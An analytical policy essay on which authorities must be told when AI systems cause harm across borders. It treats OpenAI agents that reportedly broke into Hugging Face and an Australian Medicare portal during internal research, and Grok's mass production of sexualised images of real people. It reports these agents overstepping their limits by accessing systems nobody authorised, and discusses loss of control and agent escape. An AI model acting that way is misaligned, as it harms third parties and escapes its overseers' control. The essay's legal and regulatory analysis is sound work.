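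The Commission might avoid the problem by looking at the company's other models. Tech Policy Press reported that two OpenAI models powered the agent that attacked Hugging Face. If one of them was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would have had to report the incident because of that model, whatever the other's status. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Bloomberg's sources suggested another approach, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

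Even if the Commission wins the argument, some of its remedies apply only to the EU market. It can restrict a model's availability there, or have the model withdrawn or recalled, but this doesn't affect a model that was never on sale in the EU. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can also answer that they have shut one model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. A fine based on worldwide turnover reaches further than a recall, but it punishes a company after an escape and doesn't directly control how the company runs later tests.

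### Does the victim have to be in Europe?

Neither Article 55 nor the definition of a serious incident requires a European victim, though the definition includes breaches of EU fundamental-rights law, which can occur only where that law applies. This is sensible because an agent that breaks into a company in New York could have broken into one in Munich, and a regulator that waited for a European victim would miss the warning from the New York attack.

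Still, the Act is meant to protect people in the Union, and it defines systemic risk partly by a model's impact on the Union market. A company could therefore argue that an American model's attack on an American platform does not concern the AI Office. It could argue this more strongly about the Australian Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent breached in June. Whether or not the Commission accepts this argument, the argument would be weaker if a victim were European.

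| Event | Was the model on the EU market? | Was the victim in the EU? | Did the AI Office receive a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki, May–June | OpenAI had not addressed this publicly by early September. | Very probably, as it is a German site. | Yes, on an undisclosed date. |
| RubyGems, May | Unclear. | Doubtful. An American non-profit runs it, though it has users everywhere. | No, as of 18 September. |
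| Hugging Face, July | The model with the broadest role was not. | Arguable. The company is American with a Paris office. | Yes. |
| Anthropic's three organisations, disclosed in July | Unclear. | Unclear. The Commission asked. | Anthropic supplied documents voluntarily. Whether it filed a formal report is not public. |

The wiki case has the clearest European victim but involved the least harm. Hugging Face suffered the most serious attack, but its connection to the EU is weaker and the main model involved was unreleased. If the Commission wants a precedent on dangerous escapes, it will probably have to argue the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI's objections about both the model and the victim are strongest.

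Three civil society groups say in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, that AI systems have already attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. They call for the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to recur. She is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

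### A lawsuit where OpenAI is based

The first prominent lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack was filed in California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in a complaint dated 29 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI violated the state's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing others to do so. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

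The choice of court avoids most of the Commission's difficulties. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so the court's power over it does not depend on where Hugging Face keeps its servers or whether the model was on sale. The statute also treats someone who causes access from one jurisdiction to a computer in another as having accessed it in both.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI argued that California's interest in regulating companies headquartered there did not justify a trial in the state. That argument is weaker here, because no foreign court is an obvious alternative. A better defence may be that LASST is not the victim. The computer crime law lets a computer's owner or lessee sue if they suffer a loss, and Hugging Face is not the plaintiff.

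LASST also relies on a Californian law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". European product liability law is less settled on this point. Gori noted that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. With AI, Gori said, the question is whether that argument is enough or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

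Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. If LASST succeeds, the order would bind OpenAI itself, so it could cover tests of models the company never sells in Europe and protect victims in any country.

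## An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

Australia had no counterpart to the EU's AI Office when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites in June 2026. The government learned of the break-in 84 days later, when staff read an email that OpenAI had sent the day before to an inbox they checked once a day.

The portal was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme, uses it to publish figures on matters such as spending. According to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*, the portal holds only non-sensitive statistics.

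OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released through parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened between about four and five in the morning on 19 June in Canberra, when it was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco.

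### Ninety-seven days from break-in to announcement

The dates below are in Canberra time.

| Date | What happened | Days since the previous step | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent got into the portal. | – | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident internally. | 54 | OpenAI's, though Services Australia had not noticed either |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia. | 29 | OpenAI's |
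| 11 September | Services Australia read the email. | 1 | Services Australia's |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency. | 4 | Services Australia's, including a weekend |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute had been told. | 4 | Australian officials' |
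| 22 September | Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details. | 3 | Services Australia's |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. | 2 | The government's |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in, counted in either time zone. Some reports say 84 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), for example, counts from 18 June, the American date of the break-in, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 am in Canberra, when it was still 9 September in San Francisco.

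Nobody noticed the intrusion for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it only when the Hugging Face attack in July prompted the company to review its earlier training and testing, which totaled billions of agent runs. Without that attack, Australia might never have learned of the intrusion.

The next period, of at least 29 days, is harder to excuse. Its exact length is unclear because the documents show only that the internal record existed by 12 August. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Meanwhile, it knew of a weakness in a foreign government's server that other intruders could also have used, and Services Australia could not start fixing the weakness until it knew about it.

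OpenAI's choice of address added to the delay. It wrote to an inbox meant for members of the public who spot security flaws, and it described the matter as a "security vulnerability", much as an outside researcher would. OpenAI had better contacts in the government. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

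Australia was responsible for the last 14 days of the delay. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and Services Australia took 12 days to accept OpenAI's offer to brief its security staff. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. A legal duty on OpenAI to report would not have shortened this part of the delay.

The portal was one of several government sites affected. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the company's statement of 28 September, and by 10 October OpenAI had given notice of a sixth government site. One of the databases belonged to a state, so the incidents were a matter for more than one government even within Australia. The premier of New South Wales said an OpenAI bot had accessed a research database at the state's Bureau of Crime Statistics and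 Research, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

### Three American laws that follow the developer

The obvious law to look at is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), because OpenAI has its headquarters in the state. The act has been in force since January 2026 and binds "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

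A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including OpenAI.

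SB 53's definition does not depend on where the harm occurs, so an AI-caused disaster in Brisbane would count just as one in Fresno would. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use. California therefore avoids the European dispute over whether the AI Act applies to a model before its release.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Coverage depends on the model's location. The act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so an internal model that engineers built in San Francisco and ran in Texas could fall outside it, even if the model damaged a computer in Manhattan.

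The act's original text, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, also had a wider definition of a "safety incident". It could include a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested, if this showed an increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. One could at least have argued that the Medicare break-in met that definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended act uses a narrower definition modelled on California's.

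Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also starts in January 2027. It too requires developers to report incidents to a state office. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028. An auditor could in principle find an incident that a company had decided not to report.

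Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law was in force when OpenAI discovered the break-in. Only California's could have applied.

### Testing the break-in against California's definition

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
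- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody stole the model's weights, so the first kind does not apply. The second requires harm on the scale of the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is over 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Albanese described the direct effects of the Medicare incident as minor.

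The third comes closer because OpenAI did not direct its agent to enter the portal, and many people would call that a loss of control. But no one was hurt, and SB 53 does not require reporting a loss of control without an injury.

The fourth is the only one that requires no actual harm, but it does require deception of the developer. The public accounts describe an agent getting past the defences of an Australian server, but not hiding its activity from OpenAI. If OpenAI's logs showed such concealment, the company would still have to decide whether it indicated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at a statistics portal is modest evidence of that, although an agent that could do this unprompted could presumably try the same on a hospital.

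For SB 53 to apply, the model must also have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI has not published the figure for this one. Even if the model passed that threshold, on the public facts SB 53 did not require a report. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project reads the American laws the same way.

If the break-in had counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have missed the 15-day deadline, which ran from 12 August to 27 August. The email to Services Australia went out two weeks after that. A 72-hour rule like New York's would have required a report by 15 August, but that report would have gone to a state office in the United States.

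### Could California have told Canberra?

No report to an American authority about the Medicare incident is public, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but Australian officials might not recognise their own portal in it.

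Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, and OpenAI may have described the incident in one of these. The summaries are also confidential, and a company has some freedom in deciding what its assessments cover.

If the office had received a report in August, SB 53 would have let it or the attorney general share it with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments. A court might not read the list as exhaustive, but a cautious official would probably not send a confidential company report to Canberra without clearer permission. The office would also have to weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing anything.

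The lawful route to Australia would be through the US federal government. The United States and Australia share intelligence closely, and a federal agency that received the report could alert the Australian Signals Directorate. But SB 53 does not require California to send the report to the federal government or the federal government to pass it on to Australia, and it sets no deadline for either step.

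The 24-hour rule might work better. It requires disclosure to "an authority", which includes any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, not only American ones. If an escaped agent began shutting down equipment in a Sydney hospital, the natural reading is that the developer should notify an Australian agency. But the developer could plausibly argue that the rule requires disclosure only "as required by law" and that no Australian law required it. Under either reading, the event would have to qualify as a critical safety incident.

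SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the office, which may review their reports. Services Australia could have used this channel itself in September, but only to report what it already knew.

### Australia's data breach scheme binds the victim

Australia has required organisations to report serious data breaches since 2018, under the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme in its Privacy Act. The scheme covers federal agencies and most organisations with an annual turnover of more than A$3 million. An organisation must report a breach if someone gains unauthorised access to personal information it holds, or it discloses or loses that information, and this is likely to cause serious harm to at least one person. It must notify the Information Commissioner and the people at risk as soon as practicable. If it only suspects a breach, it should finish assessing it within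 30 days.

The Medicare incident fails this test because of the kind of data involved. Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, and OpenAI's review found none. This doesn't prove that the agent accessed no personal information, and it did read non-public files, but a portal built to publish statistics is unlikely to hold patient records.

The more serious limitation is that the scheme binds whoever holds the data. Suppose the agent had copied the medical records of 10,000 patients. The duty to notify them would have fallen on Services Australia, which knew nothing until 11 September. It would then have had until 11 October to assess its suspicion. Patients could have waited 114 days from the break-in without Services Australia missing a deadline, and OpenAI would have had no duty under the scheme to shorten the wait. New South Wales has a similar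 scheme for its own agencies, which also focuses on the organisation that holds the information.

Australia's other cyber reporting rules also generally put the duty to report on the victim. The Straits Times noted that recent laws require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. These rules suit ordinary hacking, in which only the victim is likely to report anything. When an AI agent strays into another system during a test, the company running the test can be identified, has a security team and detailed logs, and may be the only party that knows about the intrusion.

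| Law | In force in summer 2026? | Who must report | Who receives the report | Did it require a report on the portal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | Not on the public facts |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Large frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Large frontier developer | A state office | No |
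| Australia, Notifiable Data Breaches scheme | Yes | Holder of the personal information | The Information Commissioner and people at risk | No, unless personal information was involved |

None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, so its email of 10 September, though late and badly addressed, was voluntary. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary committee that the decision to notify was currently at their discretion. They also said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Anthropic said a review of its own records had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

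Services Australia did have a kind of obligation to report the incident, but only within government. The government's Information Security Manual directs agencies to report cyber security incidents to the Signals Directorate as soon as possible. Services Australia reported this one four days after reading the email, on the day it confirmed the weakness.

Whether the break-in itself was a crime is a separate question. The law on hacking from abroad has its own rules about location. The Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties.

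### The rapid review and its 18 recommendations

The government also ordered a rapid review on the day of the announcement. The *Terms of Reference*, issued by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, covered reporting duties and their thresholds, AI firms' notification obligations, and whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient. The Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia took part, so the agency that had left the email unread helped review the response.

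On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not release the findings behind them, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the report showed that Australia's cyber agencies were among the best in the world. The public can't check how the reviewers reconciled that assessment with the fact that Services Australia did not detect the intrusion.

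Three recommendations bear directly on who must tell whom. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes them:

- Recommendation 3 is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents.
- Recommendation 4 is that it should explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting those who disclose them.
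- Recommendation 8 is that officials should consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that does not take reasonable steps to stop harm by a model it developed.

Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but under the text, officials would only consider it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. The government's own plans are firmer and include a bill in 2027 and a new AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cyber incidents or that refuse independent checks of their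 models.

Recommendation 3 would fill much of the gap in American law. A break-in that injured nobody would be reportable, and so might misaligned behaviour that never reached another organisation's computers. But if every odd action by an agent were reportable, officials would receive far more reports than they could read, since OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. The terms of the government's review cover reporting thresholds, but the government has not published any.

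Recommendations 4 and 8 are in tension because a company that reports an escape early also hands over evidence that it failed to prevent one. Recommendation 4 uses Australia's existing "Limited Use" protections as a model. These restrict how the Signals Directorate and the National Cyber Security Coordinator may use what a hacked business tells them, so that the business can ask for help without giving regulators evidence against it. The protections were designed for victims, so extending them to the company whose agent did the hacking is harder to justify, and broad protection could weaken the "failure to prevent" offence. Parliament could protect the contents of an early report but leave investigators free to prove the same facts from other evidence.

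A duty to notify rapidly would also have made no difference during the first 54 days, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Two of the other obligations under consideration might help there, by requiring companies to maintain security controls at every stage of development and to identify serious risks from their models. When a journalist asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

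### A developer with no Australian presence

OpenAI would be relatively easy for the new regulator to reach, because it has a lot to lose in Australia and so has good reason to respond. Technology Decisions' *OpenAI opens Australian office* describes the company's Sydney team and lists the Commonwealth Bank and the supermarket chain Coles among its customers. OpenAI also has a partnership for a large data centre in Sydney that still needs official approval.

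An agent could also come from a developer with no office, customers or plans in Australia. Whether the law would bind such a company depends on which connecting factor parliament chooses, and the government has not published a bill.

A law that applied only to companies with an Australian office would be easy to enforce, but companies could easily avoid it. A law based on the market, like the EU's, would cover any developer that offers its models to Australians. It might still miss the Medicare agent, because the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet described the model as non-public. Lawmakers could fix this by applying the law to all of a covered developer's models, released or not.

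Another model is the Privacy Act, which applies to foreign companies that carry on business in Australia. Australian decisions have read that phrase broadly. In 2023 a federal tribunal held that Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, carried on business in Australia because its software collected photographs from servers there as part of its business. By analogy, an AI developer whose agents routinely gather data from Australian websites might also carry on business there. The case would be weaker for a developer whose agent strayed onto one Australian server during a single test.

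The widest option is to base the duty on where the damage happens. The duty would then apply to any developer whose model gets into a computer in Australia, wherever the company is. This option matches the government's complaint most closely. Recommendation 8 is also closer to this option, since it attaches liability to developing a model that causes harm and does not mention selling it.

In principle, such a law would bind a small laboratory in Texas or Shenzhen, but enforcing it would be much harder. Courts in most countries do not collect another state's penalties, and a company that sells nothing in Australia loses nothing if the regulator bans its products there. For example, the Privacy Commissioner announced in 2024 that she would take no further action against Clearview, even though the tribunal had largely upheld a finding that it broke the law.

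Open models add a further difficulty. If a developer in one country publishes a model's weights and someone in a second country runs the model as an agent that breaks into a server in Australia, the developer has no logs and may never learn of the incident. A reporting duty that binds only developers would therefore produce no report. The person running the agent knows more, but may be impossible to identify.

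For developers beyond its reach, Australia depends on the laws of other countries. It can only ask California to add foreign governments to the list of bodies that may receive its reports, and to widen its definition so that a break-in without injuries counts. The terms of reference mention Australia's work towards common international standards for reporting AI safety incidents. In The Queenslander's *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026), Albanese argued that the further hacks of government sites had strengthened the case for global standards. Until such standards exist, a developer with no Australian presence can decide for itself whether to tell Canberra, as OpenAI did in September.

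## Grok's sexualised images and the many authorities that acted

The sexualised images that the chatbot Grok made around the turn of 2025 to 2026 were public as soon as they existed, unlike the Medicare break-in, which Australia learned of late because almost nobody could see it. xAI, which makes Grok and owns the social network X, had given the chatbot its own account on X. Users could ask it in a public thread to alter a photograph of a real person, and it posted the result in the same thread. Many users had it sexualise photographs of women, and some did the same with photographs of children.

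Someone in Mexico could ask Grok to sexualise a photograph of a woman in Malaysia, and people anywhere could see the result. xAI is based in California, and X serves its European users through a company in Dublin. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that abusers once needed one tool to make such an image and another channel to spread it. Grok did both in a single public post.

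### How many images, and who counted them

Use of the feature surged after Elon Musk, who runs both X and xAI, shared examples of its output on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for The New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

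The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. Using AI-assisted analysis, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and 101 of those as probably showing children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling the results up to 4.6 million images gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably show children.

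The figure for children is based on only 101 cases in the sample, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Possible mistakes about age add further uncertainty.

The two totals differ mainly because the Times counted only women, while CCDH included men and children and counted revealing clothing such as swimwear as sexualised. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH also did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Neither total is therefore a count of illegal images, which is what most regulators would need.

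Other estimates vary even more. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that 53% of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. The researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share at 85%, according to TechSpot. The detection company Copyleaks found about one non-consensual image a minute on 31 December, Indicator reported. That would be 1,440 a day, whereas the Times's estimate works out at 200,000 a day. Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and it covered only the images the company was watching.

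X limited image-making to paying users on 8 January and announced further restrictions a week later, but the abuse continued at a lower level. The most careful count for this later period, by Fontana and her colleagues, covers about 50,000 public conversations between 19 February and 27 March in which Grok made an image. About 3% produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. The study counted a case only if the user had explicitly asked for such an image and Grok had complied, so comparing this figure with CCDH's 65% would exaggerate the improvement. Private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the targets, and the public figures came from several countries.

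The requests came from many countries too. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British non-profit, analyses about 1,600 requests from a single hour on 7 January. The researchers could tie 15 of the 20 most active accounts to a country, and found them in ten countries, from Argentina to Egypt. They searched by keyword and picked a late-morning hour, so their sample is not a reliable guide to each country's share. But with the accounts this spread out, no single police force could have dealt with more than a few of the most active ones.

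### Who acted, and what tied the case to them

TechSpot listed France, the UK, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil as investigating within days. The table covers eight authorities whose approaches differ.

| Authority | Legal basis | Connecting factor | Steps and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act 2023 | Users in the UK | Opened a case against X on 12 January. No finding as of 14 October. |
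| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), UK | Data protection law | People in the UK whose data Grok used | Opened a case against X and xAI on 3 February. |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act (DSA) | Users in the EU, and X's size there | Opened a case against X on 26 January. Undecided on 3 December. |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | General Data Protection Regulation | X's European company is established in Dublin | Opened an inquiry in February, covering people across the EU. |
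| Paris prosecutor | French criminal law | Victims living in France | Investigation from 2 January. Police searched X's Paris office in February. Still investigating in March. |
| California's attorney general | State law on sexual deepfakes and unfair business practices | xAI's headquarters, and victims in the state | Investigation from 14 January, followed by a letter ordering xAI to stop. |
| Indonesia's communications ministry | Rules for online platforms | Users in Indonesia | Had blocked Grok by 12 January. Lifted the block conditionally on 1 February. |
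| Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Users in Malaysia | Had blocked Grok by 12 January. Restored access on 23 January. |

Most of these authorities relied on the service having users in their territory, which is the easiest factor to prove for a service with a public website. When Ofcom (2026) opened its case, it said that a company that wants to serve people in the UK must comply with UK law. That rule applies wherever the servers are and wherever the requester sat.

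France goes further to protect victims, because its criminal code treats an online offence as committed in France if the victim lives there. French prosecutors therefore have jurisdiction over a case involving a woman who lives in France, even if a user in Brazil asked for the image. Their inquiry has also moved beyond the images. By March, prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

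California and Ireland relied at least partly on where a company is based. Ireland can examine X's handling of data for the whole EU because data protection law gives a lead authority that role in cross-border cases. California has direct power over xAI and its staff, and if it ordered xAI to change the model itself, that change would protect people everywhere.

The laws left gaps that overlapping inquiries partly filled. Ofcom's act covers content that users share with one another, so it applies to an image that Grok posted on X but usually not to an identical one that a user made privately in the separate Grok app. The exception is pornography, for which the provider has to check users' ages. Ofcom (2026) concluded in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone service. AI Forensics found a similar gap in the DSA, which did not cover Grok's website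 and mobile apps. The ICO's inquiry includes xAI and the development of Grok, because data protection law applies to the use of a person's photograph whether or not anyone publishes the result.

Both online safety cases have moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that in October, after X changed its age checks, the regulator set aside the part about children's access to pornography without making a finding. Ofcom is still examining X's duties on illegal content. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

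### No report needed, and perhaps none owed

No authority in the table is known to have acted on a report from xAI or X. Ofcom cited "deeply concerning reports", meaning public ones. The French investigation followed a complaint by two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel. AI Forensics passed material from Grok's website to French regulators and a French hotline for child abuse images.

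xAI stayed silent for days. What some readers took for an apology was text that Grok had generated because a user asked for it, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology* (2026). It proves nothing about what xAI knew.

Few laws required the company to report the episode as an incident. The AI Act's reporting rule for high-risk systems had not started to apply, and on the public facts the episode fell outside California's narrow definition of an incident. Data breach rules did not fit either, since nobody broke into X's systems.

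Article 55 of the AI Act is the best candidate for a reporting duty, because a breach of fundamental-rights law can be a serious incident. AI Forensics notes that xAI had signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which names this kind of imagery as a risk to consider. If xAI knew of the problem by 2 January, when the French investigation began, the Code's 15-day deadline for reporting such harm ran out on 17 January. By then Ofcom, the Commission, France, California, Indonesia and Malaysia had all taken steps.

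It is uncertain whether Article 55 applied. AI Forensics leaves open whether Grok counts as a model with systemic risk, and the model that makes the images may not be the one that passes the computing threshold. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so xAI may have filed one without the public knowing.

Another EU rule, Article 18 of the DSA, is much clearer about where. A hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police of the member state concerned, and the law's preamble gives child sexual abuse as an example. This can be the state where the offence took place, or where the suspect or victim lives or is located. If the company cannot identify the state, it informs the police where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency. Article 73 of the AI Act could have included the same list.

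Article 18 deals with each offence separately, though, and so does a US federal law that requires online services to report child abuse images they know of to a national clearing house. A thousand such reports could each describe one image without showing that a single feature had produced them all. In the OECD's incident monitor, by contrast, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) records some three million images as one incident, which shows the common cause but not where any victim lives.

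The largest platforms, X among them, must also assess the risks of any new feature that could have a critical impact and send the assessment to the Commission before launching it. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists this duty among those X may have broken. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Like a report under Article 55, this early warning depends on the company's own judgement.

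Press coverage could substitute for a reporting duty here because the images were on a public website. Nobody outside xAI can count the images users make in the private app, and victims may never learn of them. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticise EU rules in *Targeted and Ignored* for relying on victims to find and report such images. Outside researchers cannot always supply the missing information either. X blocked a project on such images by the group AlgorithmWatch, according to Marsh in *Sexualized images on X*.

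### Location blocking

Location blocking makes a service, feature or piece of content unavailable to people in a particular country, usually by checking their IP address. Both governments and companies used it in the Grok case.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok entirely. X used a narrower block. Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) reported that Musk would stop Grok from making sexualised images in places where they were illegal. The company also announced a broader rule barring Grok's account on X from fulfilling requests for revealing images of real people.

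Blocking content by country lets each state apply its own law without imposing it on others. Ofcom relies on this idea, noting that the UK's act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see. That restraint makes sense for political speech, where laws differ for good reasons, but less sense for sexual images of children, which are illegal in most of the world, or for fake intimate images of a woman who objected to them.

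The main weakness of blocking is that it stops only users in the blocking country, and people elsewhere can still harm victims there. A Malaysian woman gains little if Malaysians cannot use Grok but a user in Mexico can still alter her photograph and show it to everyone outside Malaysia. In the Centre for Information Resilience's list, one of the 20 most active accounts was in Indonesia and none was known to be in Malaysia. Even if both countries' blocks had worked perfectly, at least 15 of the 20 accounts, including one that the researchers could place only in Africa, could have carried on.

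Users can also disguise their location with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. One account on the list appeared to be in the United States but had connected through the Russian version of X's app.

A rule that blocks images only "where illegal" also leaves the company to interpret the laws of nearly 200 countries. In the UK, sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent, including an AI-made one, was already an offence in January, but creating one became an offence only on 6 February. A Londoner who used the private app in January and kept the image might have committed no offence, so a literal reading of X's rule would have left the feature on.

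The EU has since banned AI systems that make such images, and the ban started to apply on 2 December 2026 (Simões, 2026, *Criar nudez falsa com IA já é ilegal na Europa*). This removes the need to judge each user's request, but the ban is still limited to the EU market. A provider could comply by switching the function off for European users, which would leave Europeans exposed to images made by users elsewhere. Shultz and colleagues note that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, and they want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility.

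### Acting all at once

The strongest argument for many authorities acting together is speed. France began investigating on 2 January, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January with a deadline of 9 January, and X imposed its first limit on 8 January. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half before the new year to below 10% by 13 to 14 January. Bad press, and perhaps nervous business partners, were also pushing X to act, so nobody can say how much of the change the regulators caused. But a single authority with a year to finish its investigation would have acted too late for almost everyone in those images.

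Regulators can also withstand political pressure better when many of them act. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration on Europe to enforce the DSA less strictly. Europe can resist that pressure more easily when Malaysia, Brazil and California's own attorney general are pursuing the same company.

Local authorities have tools that distant ones lack. French police could search an office in Paris. Ofcom tested Grok on X with its own accounts and devices in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, so its evidence does not depend entirely on X's answers. The governments of Malaysia and Indonesia could lift their blocks in exchange for safeguards, and they got a response within weeks.

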